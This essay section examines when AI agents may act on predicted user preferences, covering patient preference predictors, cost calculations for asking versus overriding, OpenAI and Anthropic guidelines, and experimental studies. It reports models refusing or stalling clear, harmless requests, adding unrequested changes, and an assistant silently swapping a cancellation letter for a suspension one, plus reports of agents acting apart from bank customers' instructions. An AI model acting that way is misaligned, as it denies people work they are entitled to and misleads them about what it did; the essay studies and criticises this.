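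In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should build AI systems that actively support human flourishing as well as prevent harm. The authors include researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. They define flourishing broadly, to include health, purpose, character and close relationships, and expect it to vary between people and cultures. They recognise that such a system could become paternalistic if it steered people towards its makers' idea of a good life, so they would let users choose. Some could have a system that simply follows instructions, while others could authorise one to bring their everyday actions into line with their long-term goals. The paper calls this "consented guidance", as opposed to "technocratic imposition".

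Consent of this kind would answer much of the objection from sovereignty, as Ulysses's order does for his crew. But his order covered a single danger for a short time. A user who ticks a box in January saying she wants help living well has not obviously agreed that her agent may refuse to order her a pizza in June. The broader the permission, the more the agent has to rely on its own estimate of what she meant, and the closer its refusals come to overriding her without consent.

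A user also needs some way to withdraw her permission. A rule against late-night shopping won't do much for her if she can cancel it at two in the morning. But if she can never cancel it, she is stuck with it even if it was a bad rule or she no longer needs it. One compromise would be to let her choose a waiting period when she sets the rule, so that a cancellation takes effect the next day. The agent would then enforce a limit she had set herself, without having to decide which of her wishes was the real one.

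## Predicting the wishes of patients who cannot speak

A patient in a coma can't give her doctors instructions, cancel earlier ones or answer questions. Somebody still has to decide how to treat her, and a prediction of what she wants wouldn't override any current request. This makes medicine the most favourable setting for acting on such predictions.

*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a married woman of 26 whose heart stops at home. An ambulance crew revives her, but lack of oxygen has severely damaged her brain. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on artificial feeding. She left no instructions, and her husband and parents strongly disagree about whether she would want the feeding to continue.

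Few cases are this stark, but about a quarter to a third of adults in hospital cannot decide for themselves when an important medical decision comes up, according to Funer and Hempeler (2026) in *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*.

### How well families predict

The best guide to a patient's wishes is an advance directive, a document in which people state how doctors should treat them, or who should decide for them, if they can no longer speak for themselves. Most people never write one, and many directives are too vague to settle the decision. In many countries, a surrogate, usually a close relative, must then choose what the patient would have chosen, a standard called substituted judgment. If nobody knows enough about the patient to do that, the surrogate decides based on the patient's best interests.

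*Paediatric Preference Prediction* separates substituted judgment into a factual question about what the patient would have decided and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. A machine might answer the factual question better than a husband does, but it could not establish that others should act on the answer.

Researchers test surrogates by asking a patient whether they would want a given treatment in a hypothetical scenario, such as a coma after a stroke, and separately asking the surrogate to predict the patient's answer. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) combined 16 such studies, with 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates. The surrogates were right 68% of the time. Surrogates whom patients had chosen were no more accurate than the default next of kin, and earlier conversations about treatment didn't improve accuracy.

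*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as no more reliable than chance, which is too harsh if random guessing is right 50% of the time. Studies of decisions about dementia have found similar accuracy, with a median of 71% in *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*.

More recent Swiss data show that people also overestimate how well they know their partners' end-of-life wishes. In *I Wish I Knew*, Meier, Wieczorek and colleagues (2025) asked 667 people aged 50 or over about their partners' wishes. More than 80% thought they knew these wishes rather well or very well, but the share who answered correctly ranged from 35% to 81%, depending on the question.

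Spouses did best on whether their partner would want to forgo life-prolonging treatment after an accident or stroke if doctors thought the partner was unlikely to recover their faculties. Of the spouses, 81.3% were right, 8.4% were wrong and the rest said they had no idea. But 94.6% of the participants wanted to forgo the treatment, so guessing "forgo" for everyone would have been more accurate than the spouses' predictions.

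Some errors come from surrogates' own wishes. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* found that people believed they should follow their partner's wishes but could not entirely put their own aside. Deciding for a patient is also distressing. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite a study in which a third of surrogates in intensive care developed symptoms of post-traumatic stress, as did nearly 82% of those who had made end-of-life decisions. A tool that was only as accurate as relatives might still be worth having if it made the decision less distressing.

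### Predicting from other people's answers

The stranger's guess is the basic idea behind the patient preference predictor, which uses the wishes of similar people to estimate what a patient would want. *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2007) tested a very crude version. It predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and would otherwise refuse it. The rule was right in 78.5% of cases, and surrogates were right in 78.4% of the same cases. These cases were probably easier than those in the wider review.

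The rule used no information about the individual patient. Shalowitz and colleagues expected a better version to include characteristics such as age, education and religion. In their example, a 70-year-old Native American man with a PhD and severe Alzheimer's disease catches pneumonia. They argue that if 90% of similar men would refuse antibiotics in that condition, doctors have strong evidence that he would too.

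Annette Rid and David Wendler turned this into a formal proposal in 2014. They suggested that a predictor could serve as an aid to discussion, a weak default that applies unless the surrogate objects, or a strong default that gives way only to compelling evidence that it conflicts with the patient's values. The more influence the prediction has over the decision, the more accurate it needs to be. A surrogate can ignore a poor prediction offered as a discussion aid, but would need compelling evidence to override the same prediction if it were a strong default.

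### Predicting from the patient's own records

In 2024, Earp and colleagues proposed a personalised predictor, a language model fine-tuned on material by or about one patient, such as emails, blog posts, medical records and answers to questionnaires. Patients could also play phone games that made them trade one medical outcome against another. The model would estimate which treatment the patient would want, how strongly, and how much say she would want her family to have. It might predict that S would want the feeding to continue, even if most women of her age and background would not.

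As of April 2026, nobody had completed and formally tested such a system. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, who defend the proposal, say they are working on one in their reply to critics that month, *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*.

*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (Starke, Schopp and colleagues, 2025) describes three statistical models from Switzerland that used survey data from 1,811 people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart or breathing stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and the third added more detail about personal preferences. All three predicted better than the participants' partners, with accuracy of up to 70.6%.

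The models' advantage over simple guessing is real but small. In the sample that Meier and colleagues took from the same Swiss survey, 63.3% of people wanted resuscitation, so guessing "yes" for everyone would be right about that often. The models probably do about seven points better, though this compares different samples. They also covered only one question, and none was trained on a person's emails or other writings.

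Earp and colleagues hope for much more, citing the interview-based simulations by Park et al. and suggesting that accuracy of about 85% would be far better than most surrogates achieve. However, the 85% is a normalised score, unlike the surrogates' 68%. In the current version of Park et al.'s study, the simulations' unadjusted accuracy is 69.4%, mostly on questions about social attitudes. Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, adds that those simulations were given the whole interview, while a fine-tuned model would have to learn from years of scattered material.

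### Whether a correct answer is enough

The philosophers Stephen John and Nathaniel Sharadin argued that even a very accurate population-based predictor uses the wrong kind of evidence to respect a patient's autonomy. The man with pneumonia might well refuse antibiotics, but his reason would not be that 90% of men like him refuse them. On John's strongest version of the view, people deciding for a patient should consider only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient did consider or would have considered.

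Accepting this objection would rule out much of what relatives do now, since they also guess from what people of a certain age or faith tend to want. But the objection explains why a correct prediction can seem disrespectful. If a doctor told the man's daughter that they were withholding antibiotics because of his education and ancestry, she could reasonably reply that nobody had thought about her father.

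Personalised prediction was meant to answer this objection by using the patient's own words and choices. Its defenders also question how much the reasons matter. They argue that if a grandfather would refuse treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full recovery, knowing this helps his family even if they never learn why. This argument is persuasive if he once stated that preference, but less persuasive if a model inferred it from his shopping.

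They add that a language model could give reasons for its predictions, and relatives could assess those reasons. For instance, it might cite a 1990 email in which the patient told a friend that he would never want to be kept alive unable to communicate, as the friend's father had been.

Marchegiani replies that in such a case the family should simply read the email. Fine-tuning removes the date, the recipient and any sign that the writer was joking, all of which matter to a decision about someone's life. If the patient never wrote anything relevant, the model will fall back on patterns from other people while imitating the patient's style, and the family may mistake a guess about the population for the patient's own view. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant passages and show them word for word, with their dates and sources, sorted by whether they support or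 oppose the treatment.

The search tool seems clearly better when a patient has left explicit statements. The choice is harder when she left no statement but many faint clues, such as a habit of stopping medicines that made her drowsy. A model might combine these clues better than an exhausted family could. But nobody has shown that a language model can do this for medical decisions, and the digital twins in earlier tests extracted less from people's records than ordinary statistics did.

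Jakob Mainz also objects that patients may care how others work out their preferences, as well as which treatment they get. A woman might want her husband to decide for her even if software would judge her wishes more accurately. Earp and colleagues would have the model predict this preference too, but it might have to read her emails to do so, which may be what she objects to. They would prefer to get people's permission in advance and to honour any refusal. If she has neither given nor refused permission, a surrogate could consent for her.

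#### Which preference to predict

Ben Schwan asked whether a predictor should predict the choice a patient would actually make or the one that best fits her values. Earp and colleagues favor the one that fits her values. They would not withhold an intravenous drug just because a morbid fear of needles would have made the patient refuse it. Enoch used a similar case to examine hypothetical consent.

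This answer makes the predictor more morally attractive but much harder to test. Existing studies score a prediction as correct if it matches what a person says they would choose, so a model that discounted the fear of needles would score worse. The model's designers would also have to decide which refusals express a patient's values and which express a fear or weakness she would disown, and they can't tell this from her behaviour alone.

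Factual mistakes can also distort what patients say they want. In *Overestimation of Survival Rates of Cardiopulmonary Resuscitation Is Associated with Higher Preferences*, Meier, Vilpert and colleagues (2023) found that older Swiss adults who overestimated the chance of surviving resuscitation were more likely to want it. A model that perfectly predicted who would say yes to resuscitation would reproduce choices based on this mistake. A doctor can explain the odds to a conscious patient and ask again.

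### What patients, families and doctors think

Most people seem to like the idea of a predictor. In a survey of 1,169 people, 78.9% said that if a car accident left them unable to decide, they would want doctors and relatives to use one, and 15.2% said they would not (Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues, 2025, *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*).

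Howard and colleagues interviewed 26 people who had recently made medical decisions for someone else. Twenty-one supported predictors if they made surrogates more accurate. The other five would not use one because they based their decisions on the patient's best interests rather than on what the patient would have chosen. A major theme was that surrogates should choose how to make the decision, including whether to consult a predictor, even if the patient would have preferred something else. This is hard to reconcile with substituted judgment, under which the surrogate's role is to carry out the patient's wishes.

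Some surrogates also feared that hospitals would use predictors to deny expensive care, or that the predictions would be biased against minorities. More than half of those interviewed were African American. The sample is too small to show how common these views are, but the fear about cost is sensible. A hospital that saves money when a patient is predicted to refuse treatment has the same conflict of interest as a travel agent's software that earns a commission on the more expensive ticket.

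Doctors were more hesitant. *Artificial Intelligence to support ethical decision-making for incapacitated patients* (Benzinger, Epping and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 200 anaesthesiologists and 200 internists in Germany about an imagined program for patients with no valid directive and largely unknown wishes. In their written comments, 122 doctors hoped for faster decisions and 88 for more objective ones. But 146 worried that the program would dehumanise the decision, 55 that colleagues would rely on it too much and 46 that its predictions would be wrong. The doctors viewed clinical ethics services, in which people discuss a case together, more favourably than the program.

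One doctor pointed out that irrational decisions are sometimes legitimate. Another warned that many healthy people can't imagine living with a disability, while disabled people often report a good quality of life and want every available treatment. A predictor trained on healthy people's answers could therefore be wrong about the patients who most depend on it. A directive that someone wrote while healthy could be wrong for the same reason, but at least the mistake would be the patient's own.

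### When a prediction contradicts a signed directive

Suppose Helen, aged 71, signs a directive refusing a ventilator if a stroke leaves her unlikely ever to communicate again. Two years later she has such a stroke. A model trained on her emails and medical records predicts that she would want the ventilator.

If the directive is only evidence of what Helen wants, her doctors should weigh it against the prediction. People misread forms and change their minds. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their preferences unpredictably. Assume, generously, that a directive matches what its author would now choose 85% of the time. Assume also that the directive and the predictor make mistakes independently, and that without either one, Helen would be equally likely to accept or refuse the ventilator. If the predictor's accuracy is *a*,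 the odds that she would refuse are (0.85/0.15) × (1 − *a*)/*a*.

| Accuracy of the predictor | Chance that Helen would refuse the ventilator |
|---|---|
| 70% | 71% |
| 85% | 50% |
| 90% | 39% |

The doctors should follow her written directive refusing the ventilator if the predictor is about as good as the Swiss models, but they should connect the ventilator if the predictor is right 90% of the time.

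Most people would find that conclusion disturbing, and Funer and Hempeler explain why by quoting the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock, who wrote that advance directives are "performative, not merely evidentiary". Helen made a decision when she signed hers. A will works the same way. If she leaves her house to her niece, her executor can't give it to her nephew because a model of her emails shows she had grown fonder of him. On this view, a more accurate predictor still has no authority over a valid directive that covers the situation.

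Funer and Hempeler therefore rank expressed wishes above predicted ones, and note that supporters of predictors accept this ranking. Earp and colleagues propose using predictors for patients whose directives are missing or don't cover what has happened. So even the technology's main advocates would not use it to overrule Helen.

Her doctors could still treat the prediction as a reason to check whether the form is really hers, whether it covers this kind of stroke and whether she later withdrew it. If the prediction rests on an email from last month in which she told her sister that she had torn up the form, the doctors have evidence of a newer decision. That email would matter just as much if her sister had found it. If the directive said only "no heroic measures", someone would have to work out what Helen meant, and a prediction could help.

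### Patients who can still answer

The alternative to a predictor for S is the judgment of her husband and parents, who disagree with each other and, like most surrogates, may be wrong about a third of the time. If she woke up and could decide for herself, the alternative would be her own decision. None of the studies of surrogates or predictors shows that a model is more accurate than a competent patient's decision about the treatment she is being offered, and none could, because they measure accuracy against patients' own answers.

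Permission to act on a prediction also depends on the patient being unable to decide for herself. Once she can understand the choice, her doctors have to ask her, just as an agent that rebooks a cancelled flight for a sleeping traveller has to accept what she decides when she wakes up.

Learning what a patient values is not enough if it has little effect on a model's advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) gave four language models two medical cases and added statements of what the patient cared about, such as quality of life over length of life. The models acknowledged the patient's values every time, but their ratings of how aggressive the treatment should be moved by an average of 0.5 to 1.1 points on a five-point scale. With two cases and no doctors' judgments for comparison, the pilot can't show how far the ratings should have moved. The results do suggest that a model's assurance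 that it has considered a patient's wishes is poor evidence that those wishes changed its advice.

Funer and Hempeler would rather use AI to help people make decisions in advance, while they can still answer for themselves. Heidi Mertes similarly argues that the personalised predictor is needlessly elaborate when a simpler tool would do. Earp and colleagues reply that decades of effort have persuaded too few people to write advance directives. They also cite a 2021 review that found no evidence that planning ahead brought end-of-life care closer to patients' goals.

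Angela Ballantyne and Rochelle Style suggested combining the two approaches by having a predictor draft a directive, which the person would then correct and approve while still able to. Helen could strike out a wrong prediction about ventilators years before it mattered, and whatever she signed would be her decision. She would have to read the draft carefully, though, because many people in the choice-blindness experiments defended choices they had never made. It might be safer to leave the most important questions blank for her to answer.

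## Whether to obey, ask or act on the prediction

The traveller can answer a question, unlike a patient in a coma. If her agent expects her to regret the cheapest flight, it can tell her about the layover before it pays. The argument for overriding requests leaves out this option, because premise 4 compares acting on the agent's estimate only with obeying. If asking would give her a better result than either, premise 5 (that a helper should do what gives the person the better result) supports asking.

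An agent that disagrees with a request can do at least four things short of overriding it:

- ask the person which option they prefer;
- carry out the request and suggest an alternative;
- take a step that the person can undo, such as holding a seat on the direct flight while she decides;
- act on an assumption, tell the person what it was, and let them correct it.

If she never reads the agent's message, a question leaves her without a ticket, a suggestion leaves her with the ticket she asked for, and a stated assumption leaves her with the one the agent chose. Stating an assumption therefore works well for gaps in a request, such as which seat to book. If the agent does this with something she explicitly ruled out, it has overridden her, even though it told her.

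### The cost of a question

Suppose the agent is 80% sure, even after taking her request into account, that the traveller would pay more to avoid the layover. If it obeys and she would have preferred the direct flight, she loses $150, which is what the better journey was worth to her beyond the extra fare. If it buys the direct flight and she wanted the cheapest after all, she loses $400. That covers the $250 difference in fares and, say, $150 for the trouble and annoyance. Answering a question takes $5 worth of her time, and we can assume for now that she answers correctly. The expected losses are:

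- obeying: 0.8 × $150 = $120;
- overriding: 0.2 × $400 = $80;
- asking: $5.

The prediction does beat obedience here, as premise 4 requires, but asking beats both easily. The result depends on how sure the agent is.

| Agent's confidence that she would prefer the direct flight | Obey | Override | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | $84 | $176 | $5 |
| 80% | $120 | $80 | $5 |
| 95% | $142.50 | $20 | $5 |
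| 98.75% | $148.13 | $5 | $5 |
| 99.5% | $149.25 | $2 | $5 |

Overriding becomes better than obeying when the agent is about 73% confident (400/550). It becomes better than asking only when (1 − *p*) × $400 is less than $5, so the agent must be more than 98.75% sure. The first row uses 56% because Ellis and Huang's results imply that past choices were right that often when they conflicted with written guidance. Those results are about lotteries rather than flights, so the row is only an illustration, but an agent with that record should obey if it can't ask.

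Letting her decide also protects her from an overconfident agent, as in the off-switch game. If the agent is 80% sure but right only 60% of the time, overriding her loses her $160 on average, rather than the $80 implied by its confidence, while asking still costs $5.

So far, her request has counted only as evidence in the calculation, but it is also a decision about her own money. If she would mind even a correct override as much as losing $50, overriding has an expected loss of $120, which is no better than obeying.

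### Many questions, unreliable answers and deadlines

A trip involves dozens of small choices, so an agent can't usefully ask about all of them. Twenty questions at $5 each would cost $100, which is more than the expected loss from overriding her on the layover. A sensible rule is to ask when the chance of a mistake, multiplied by its cost, is greater than the cost of the question. If the agent predicts with 80% confidence that she wants an aisle seat, and a mistake would cost her $10, the expected loss is $2. That is less than the $5 cost of asking, so the agent should book the seat.

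The downside of asking another question probably also grows with the number already asked. Someone who has approved nineteen harmless suggestions may approve the twentieth without reading it, and the agent then learns nothing from the answer. It would do better to list its minor assumptions (aisle seat, one checked bag, no hotel) in one message and ask only about the layover.

Her answers may also be wrong, for example because she misreads the dates. If she answers wrongly with probability *e*, asking has an expected loss of $5 + *e* × ($120 + $80). At an error rate of 10%, that is $25, well below the $80 expected loss from overriding. An agent that was 80% sure would do better by overriding only if she were wrong more than 37.5% of the time. A 10% error rate does, however, lower the confidence at which overriding beats asking from 98.75% to about 94.7%.

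The agent should also accept the traveller's answer. If she turns down the direct flight, the chance that she answered wrongly is 0.08/0.26, or about 31%. The expected loss is then $46 if the agent accepts her answer and $277 if it overrides her. The opposite holds in Neth's hotel-booking example because Alice has little to lose from a bad hotel, whereas a wrong override is expensive for the traveller.

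Deadlines make the choice harder. Suppose she is asleep and both fares expire at midnight. The agent can't ask in time, and overriding her instruction (an expected loss of $80) looks better than obeying it ($120). But if the airline will hold each fare until morning for $20, the agent can hold both and ask her when she wakes, for a total of $45. If she hasn't replied when the holds expire, it can buy the ticket she asked for.

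If the airline won't hold fares, the agent has to choose, and on these figures the case for the direct flight is at its strongest. She could prevent the problem by telling the agent in advance what to do when it can't reach her.

### OpenAI's rules

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in a public document called the Model Spec. On 29 October 2026, it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation, and according to the broadcaster CNA, OpenAI uses it to mean that models should understand what users, developers and OpenAI intend and value, rather than simply follow instructions literally.

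OpenAI rules out treating that as permission to act on predictions, in a passage quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz, who compared the old and new versions in the newsletter thezvi. OpenAI warns that a purely literal model fails in the cases its users did not anticipate, where they most need its abilities. But a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants substitutes its own judgement for theirs and risks "paternalism or worse".

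OpenAI says the model should consider how a user might respond to overlooked facts or more time to think, and raise these things when appropriate. If someone is about to send an angry email, the model can point out that they may regret it. But it should not treat its forecast of what they will eventually decide as "a decision the user has already made". OpenAI thus rejects the step from premise 3 to overriding the user, even when the forecast is accurate.

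Mowshowitz reports that the model should follow both the letter and the spirit of an instruction. It should check with users when it expects they might not endorse a request on reflection, or when they might want to take a new opportunity. If a request is ambiguous, the model should try to cover the possible meanings. If it can't, it should ask or offer a safer alternative.

OpenAI illustrates these rules with cases much like the traveller's. In one, described in Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), someone wants help comparing job offers. The model may use a priority they mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, as long as it states that assumption and lets them correct it. In another, a user who once said they were a committed Democrat asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should give both sides' arguments unless the user has explicitly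 asked for a partisan account.

A third user asks for chicken pad thai for under $20, and an old order confirmation in their email mentions a severe peanut allergy. OpenAI wants the model to find a restaurant and then ask whether to add a note about the allergy. The model shouldn't order without asking first, and it shouldn't add the note on its own, because the user never told it about the allergy. Mowshowitz finds the example odd, since pad thai normally comes with crushed peanuts. That strengthens the case for asking, because either the email is misleading or the request is a dangerous mistake.

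The rules for standing instructions are more debatable. Suppose someone has told the model not to let them order sweets on impulse, and later asks for a lava cake. The model should ask whether they want to make an exception, and order the cake if they do. If they ask for the cake "even though I told you not to", it should order straight away. If they want cupcakes for their child's class, it shouldn't ask anything, according to Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*.

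OpenAI applies the general principle that a later instruction replaces an earlier one with the same authority. This protects people who have changed their minds, like the man who gave up wine. But if someone sets a rule to restrain themselves and later asks to break it, the AI asks only one question before following the new instruction. Mowshowitz thinks people should be able to bind themselves more firmly, with a rule that at least takes real effort to undo.

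OpenAI is stricter when the model spends money or acts for someone. Clubic describes two examples. In the first, a model booking a business trip to London proposes limits of $4,000 and 24 hours. It must then stay within them, even if exceeding them would serve the user's interests. In the second, a model told to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means finds that the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The model may not invent a death in the family. It should admit that it failed and ask whether the user wants to pay.

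A model with permission to pay a supplier's regular invoices under $5,000 must still stop and ask if the supplier's bank details change. The permission saves the user a question every month, and, as in the flight calculation, the model asks only when there is a sign that a mistake could be expensive.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026) also describes guidance on side effects. Under this guidance, models should minimise irreversible actions, keep their actions in proportion to the goal, avoid bad surprises and favour reversible steps, while still finishing the task reasonably quickly. In the October version, users can change these defaults by explicit instruction.

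### Anthropic's rules

Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, relies more on judgement. It lists five things Claude should pay attention to when someone gives it a task, and each would matter to an agent booking the flight.

| What Claude should consider | Anthropic's example | What it might be for the traveller |
|---|---|---|
| Immediate desires | Someone asking for "a word that means happy" may want several | A cheap ticket to Washington |
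| Final goals | Someone fixing one bug wants the whole program to work, so Claude should point out other bugs | Arriving in time and fit for her meeting |
| Background standards | A programmer wants Claude to keep to the language they are using | An airport she can get to |
| Autonomy | Claude can object to the way a user wants a bug fixed, but should try to fix it that way | Her right to accept the layover |
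| Wellbeing | Claude might notice the stress of a user who will lose their job if the code fails | A night's sleep |

Anthropic wants Claude to interpret a request "neither too literally nor too liberally", and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants. Claude should ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous. It should also give weight to people's long-term flourishing without being paternalistic.

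In the flight case, the two companies' rules lead to much the same behaviour. The agent should mention the layover and, if the traveller still wants the cheapest ticket, buy it. Neither company asks its models to override an ordinary, harmless request because they predict the user would prefer something else. Both require models to refuse some requests, but mainly to prevent serious harm rather than to satisfy a user's unstated preferences.

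OpenAI and Anthropic reach similar positions in different ways. OpenAI ranks instructions by their source in what it calls a chain of command, and illustrates the hard cases with examples of good and bad responses. It said in March that training models to obey or disobey according to its own view of what is good for society would mean judging morality on a very broad scale. Anthropic says it generally prefers good values and judgement to strict rules, because rules can't anticipate every situation. It therefore tells Claude to balance autonomy and wellbeing without giving it a formula.

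Anthropic's approach could handle unusual cases better but is harder for users to predict. A model that gave wellbeing a little too much weight could become paternalistic while still seeming to follow Anthropic's text. OpenAI's rule that a forecast is not a decision gives the traveller clearer protection. But OpenAI also tells its models to check even clear requests that a person might regret, and a model that did this too often could become a nuisance.

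OpenAI acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the October text. In March it said such gaps can arise because training lags behind the document, accidentally teaches the wrong behaviour, misses situations that arise only in real use, or generalises in unintended ways. Anthropic likewise warns that Claude may not always live up to its constitution.

### How models respond to a change of mind

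Experiments suggest that models can ask too little or too much. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) found that when people reveal a task bit by bit, models often guess the missing details early and then rely too heavily on the guess. An agent that did this after hearing only part of a travel plan would choose flights when it should ask about them. Models can also ask for clarification when a request is already clear.

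*When History Overrides Intent* (Wei Yang, 2026) studied what happens when an instruction contradicts the preceding conversation. In the main test, a simulated executive spent ten rounds talking with a model about the decision, made four months earlier, to remove a senior employee named Alex. In some runs, the executive defended the decision or wavered about it, then asked for an email offering Alex the job back. In others, the executive came to regret it, then asked for an announcement ruling out Alex's return.

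In a second test, a founder talked through worries about taking a company public, decided to keep it private, and asked for an email to tell the board. The request was clear and harmless in both tests.

| Model | Wrote the message about Alex | Wrote the email keeping the company private |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4 of 45 runs | 0 of 15 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 26 of 45 | 0 of 15 |
| GLM-5 | 34 of 45 | 7 of 15 |
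| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.1-Pro | 44 of 45 | 1 of 15 |
| GPT-5.5 (GPT-5.4 in the second test) | 45 of 45 | 0 of 15 |

The earlier conversation caused the difference. When Yang gave five of the models the requests about Alex without it, they wrote all 130 messages.

In 49 of the 73 runs where a model didn't write the message about Alex, it held the message back while it questioned the decision or asked for an explanation. Claude accounted for 38 of these. The executive's meaning was obvious, and Claude was asking whether the executive should want it. In Anthropic's own example of respecting autonomy, Claude objects to a bug fix and then does it the user's way. If Claude had followed that example here, it would have written the message and added its concerns. The executive gave no reason for the change, so a human adviser might well have asked about it too, but would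 probably not have made writing the message depend on the answer.

Kimi usually refused outright. It wrote the message in 8 of 15 runs when the executive had been sure that removing Alex was right, but in only 4 of 15 when the executive had expressed doubts. If agents commonly behave like this, people who think aloud in front of them may find it harder to change course later.

Some models wrote the message but made changes nobody had asked for. This happened in 71 of the 197 messages about Alex, and DeepSeek in particular often added apologies or self-blame. In the test with the founder, 36 of 90 responses were emails saying the company was pausing or delaying its plans to go public. A founder who skimmed the email before sending it would have told the board something untrue.

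Models can have an opinion without acting on it. When Yang later asked each model whether there was anything else the executive should hear, 268 of 270 replies included a view based on the earlier conversation. GPT-5.5 had already written every message, and all of its replies included a view.

#### What people did next

To see how such behaviour affects people, Yang had 360 American adults make an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. Each participant worked with a scripted AI assistant to write to other investors in support of the company. When the lead investor then withdrew $6,000, all the participants chose to pull out completely and told the assistant to prepare a letter cancelling their investment. The assistant responded in one of six ways.

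| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation letter | Sent a suspension letter instead | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation letter | 88.3% | 0% | 11.7% |
| Asked whether they wanted to hear its view first | 60.7% | 0% | 39.3% |
| Openly resisted, citing their earlier letter | 59.6% | 0% | 40.4% |
| Reopened the decision without citing what they had said | 55.0% | 0% | 45.0% |
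| Reopened the decision by citing their own main reason for investing | 46.8% | 0% | 53.2% |
| Wrote a letter that only suspended the investment, without telling them | 11.7% | 75.0% | 13.3% |

The last row shows a true override, and most people accepted it. Participants who received the substituted letter rated the assistant as hardly questioning their decision (2.57 out of 7, compared with 2.52 for the assistant that obeyed). They could have asked for changes, and if they had asked the assistant to announce the exit, it would have written a correct letter.

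The substituted letter seems to have changed what some people said they wanted. In the group given that letter, 70% later said they would rather suspend than cancel, compared with 43.3% of participants whose assistant obeyed. Of the 45 people who sent the suspension letter, 34 said afterwards that they wanted suspension. A defender of overriding could argue that the assistant read these 34 correctly, since many people preferred suspension even when the assistant obeyed. But Yang asked the question after they had sent the letter, so some of them may have been defending a swapped choice, as in the choice-blindness experiments. The other 11 still said they wanted to cancel, although they had sent the suspension letter.

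In the second row, asking for permission to give a view reduced the share of people who sent a letter by almost 28 percentage points compared with simply obeying. Yang concludes that systems should save such questions for important decisions. But some people who sent nothing may have had a good reason to reconsider, so not all of the drop is necessarily a loss.

If 28% of travellers who got a question ended up without a ticket, and this cost each of them $100, asking about the layover would cost $33 instead of $5. Asking would still be better than overriding, which has an expected loss of $80, unless going without a ticket cost more than about $270. The agent can also make it easier to finish the task after a question. Yang's assistant had no letter ready when it asked, so participants had to take another step to get one. A travel agent could show the cheapest ticket, ready to buy, next to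 the warning about the layover, though the experiment didn't test this kind of question.

The investment was fictional and the assistant followed a fixed script, so these effects may differ in size for real purchases. Yang also excluded 125 people who took part during a fault on the recruitment platform, but including them gave similar results.

People describe the same behaviour in everyday use. Yang collected 118 public reports of it, though these can't show how common it is. In one, a user asked for a final image prompt and the assistant refused, listing the earlier "final" attempts and calling the requests procrastination. In another, an assistant declined to write a complete piece of code because the programmer, who wanted to learn, had told it not to at the start of the project. The programmer was delighted. The second assistant was following an earlier order, as Ulysses's crew did,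 whereas the first had decided to supervise the user without being asked.

### Agents that act without a request

Some of the latest personal agents, including Meta's Muse, launched in September 2026, and one from a startup called Instinct, can act without waiting for an explicit request, according to the Hindustan Times. The Romanian news site HotNews describes similar products from other companies, including OpenAI's Dots, which complete a whole project while the user does something else. Anthropic's Claude Duet checks a person's work applications and prepares a summary each morning.

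An agent that acts unprompted has no specific request to obey or override, so it depends even more on its estimate of what the person wants. A wrong estimate hardly matters for a morning summary, which the user can ignore, but an unwanted purchase costs them money. Muse asks its user for approval when it needs it, which is the right arrangement if it asks at the right moments. It can also make mistakes unrelated to preferences. When a journalist from The Verge used it to look for the best prices, it recommended a shop that didn't deliver to their address.

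People are giving these agents the means to spend. More than 10 million people downloaded the Muse app in a little over a month, and Instinct says that about 40% of its users connect a credit card within three weeks. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, expects Muse to earn money from subscriptions and a cut of the transactions it carries out. If that cut grows with the price, Meta will earn more whenever Muse predicts that a traveller would prefer the more expensive flight. Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts* mentions that Meta offers free cover of up to $1,000 per claim for problems with purchases, such as damage, loss and price drops.

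Banks have reacted more cautiously. In October 2026, Axios reported that several large American banks had detected AI agents in customers' accounts, and that some seemed to act independently of the customers' instructions. Mint's *US banks allegedly detect unauthorised AI agents accessing customer accounts* describes the report in detail, which relied on people familiar with the matter. Two people also confirmed to Reuters that the banks had restricted agents' access, according to Gulf News' *Major US banks block AI agents from accessing customer accounts*. Neither news agency confirmed that any customer had lost money, and Morgan Stanley said it had not seen rogue agents on its platforms.

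This is weak evidence that agents are overriding their users. The news accounts don't include what the customers asked for, so the agents may have acted on a prediction, misread an instruction or done what someone told them. A bank can't easily distinguish these cases either, because it sees only the login and the transaction.

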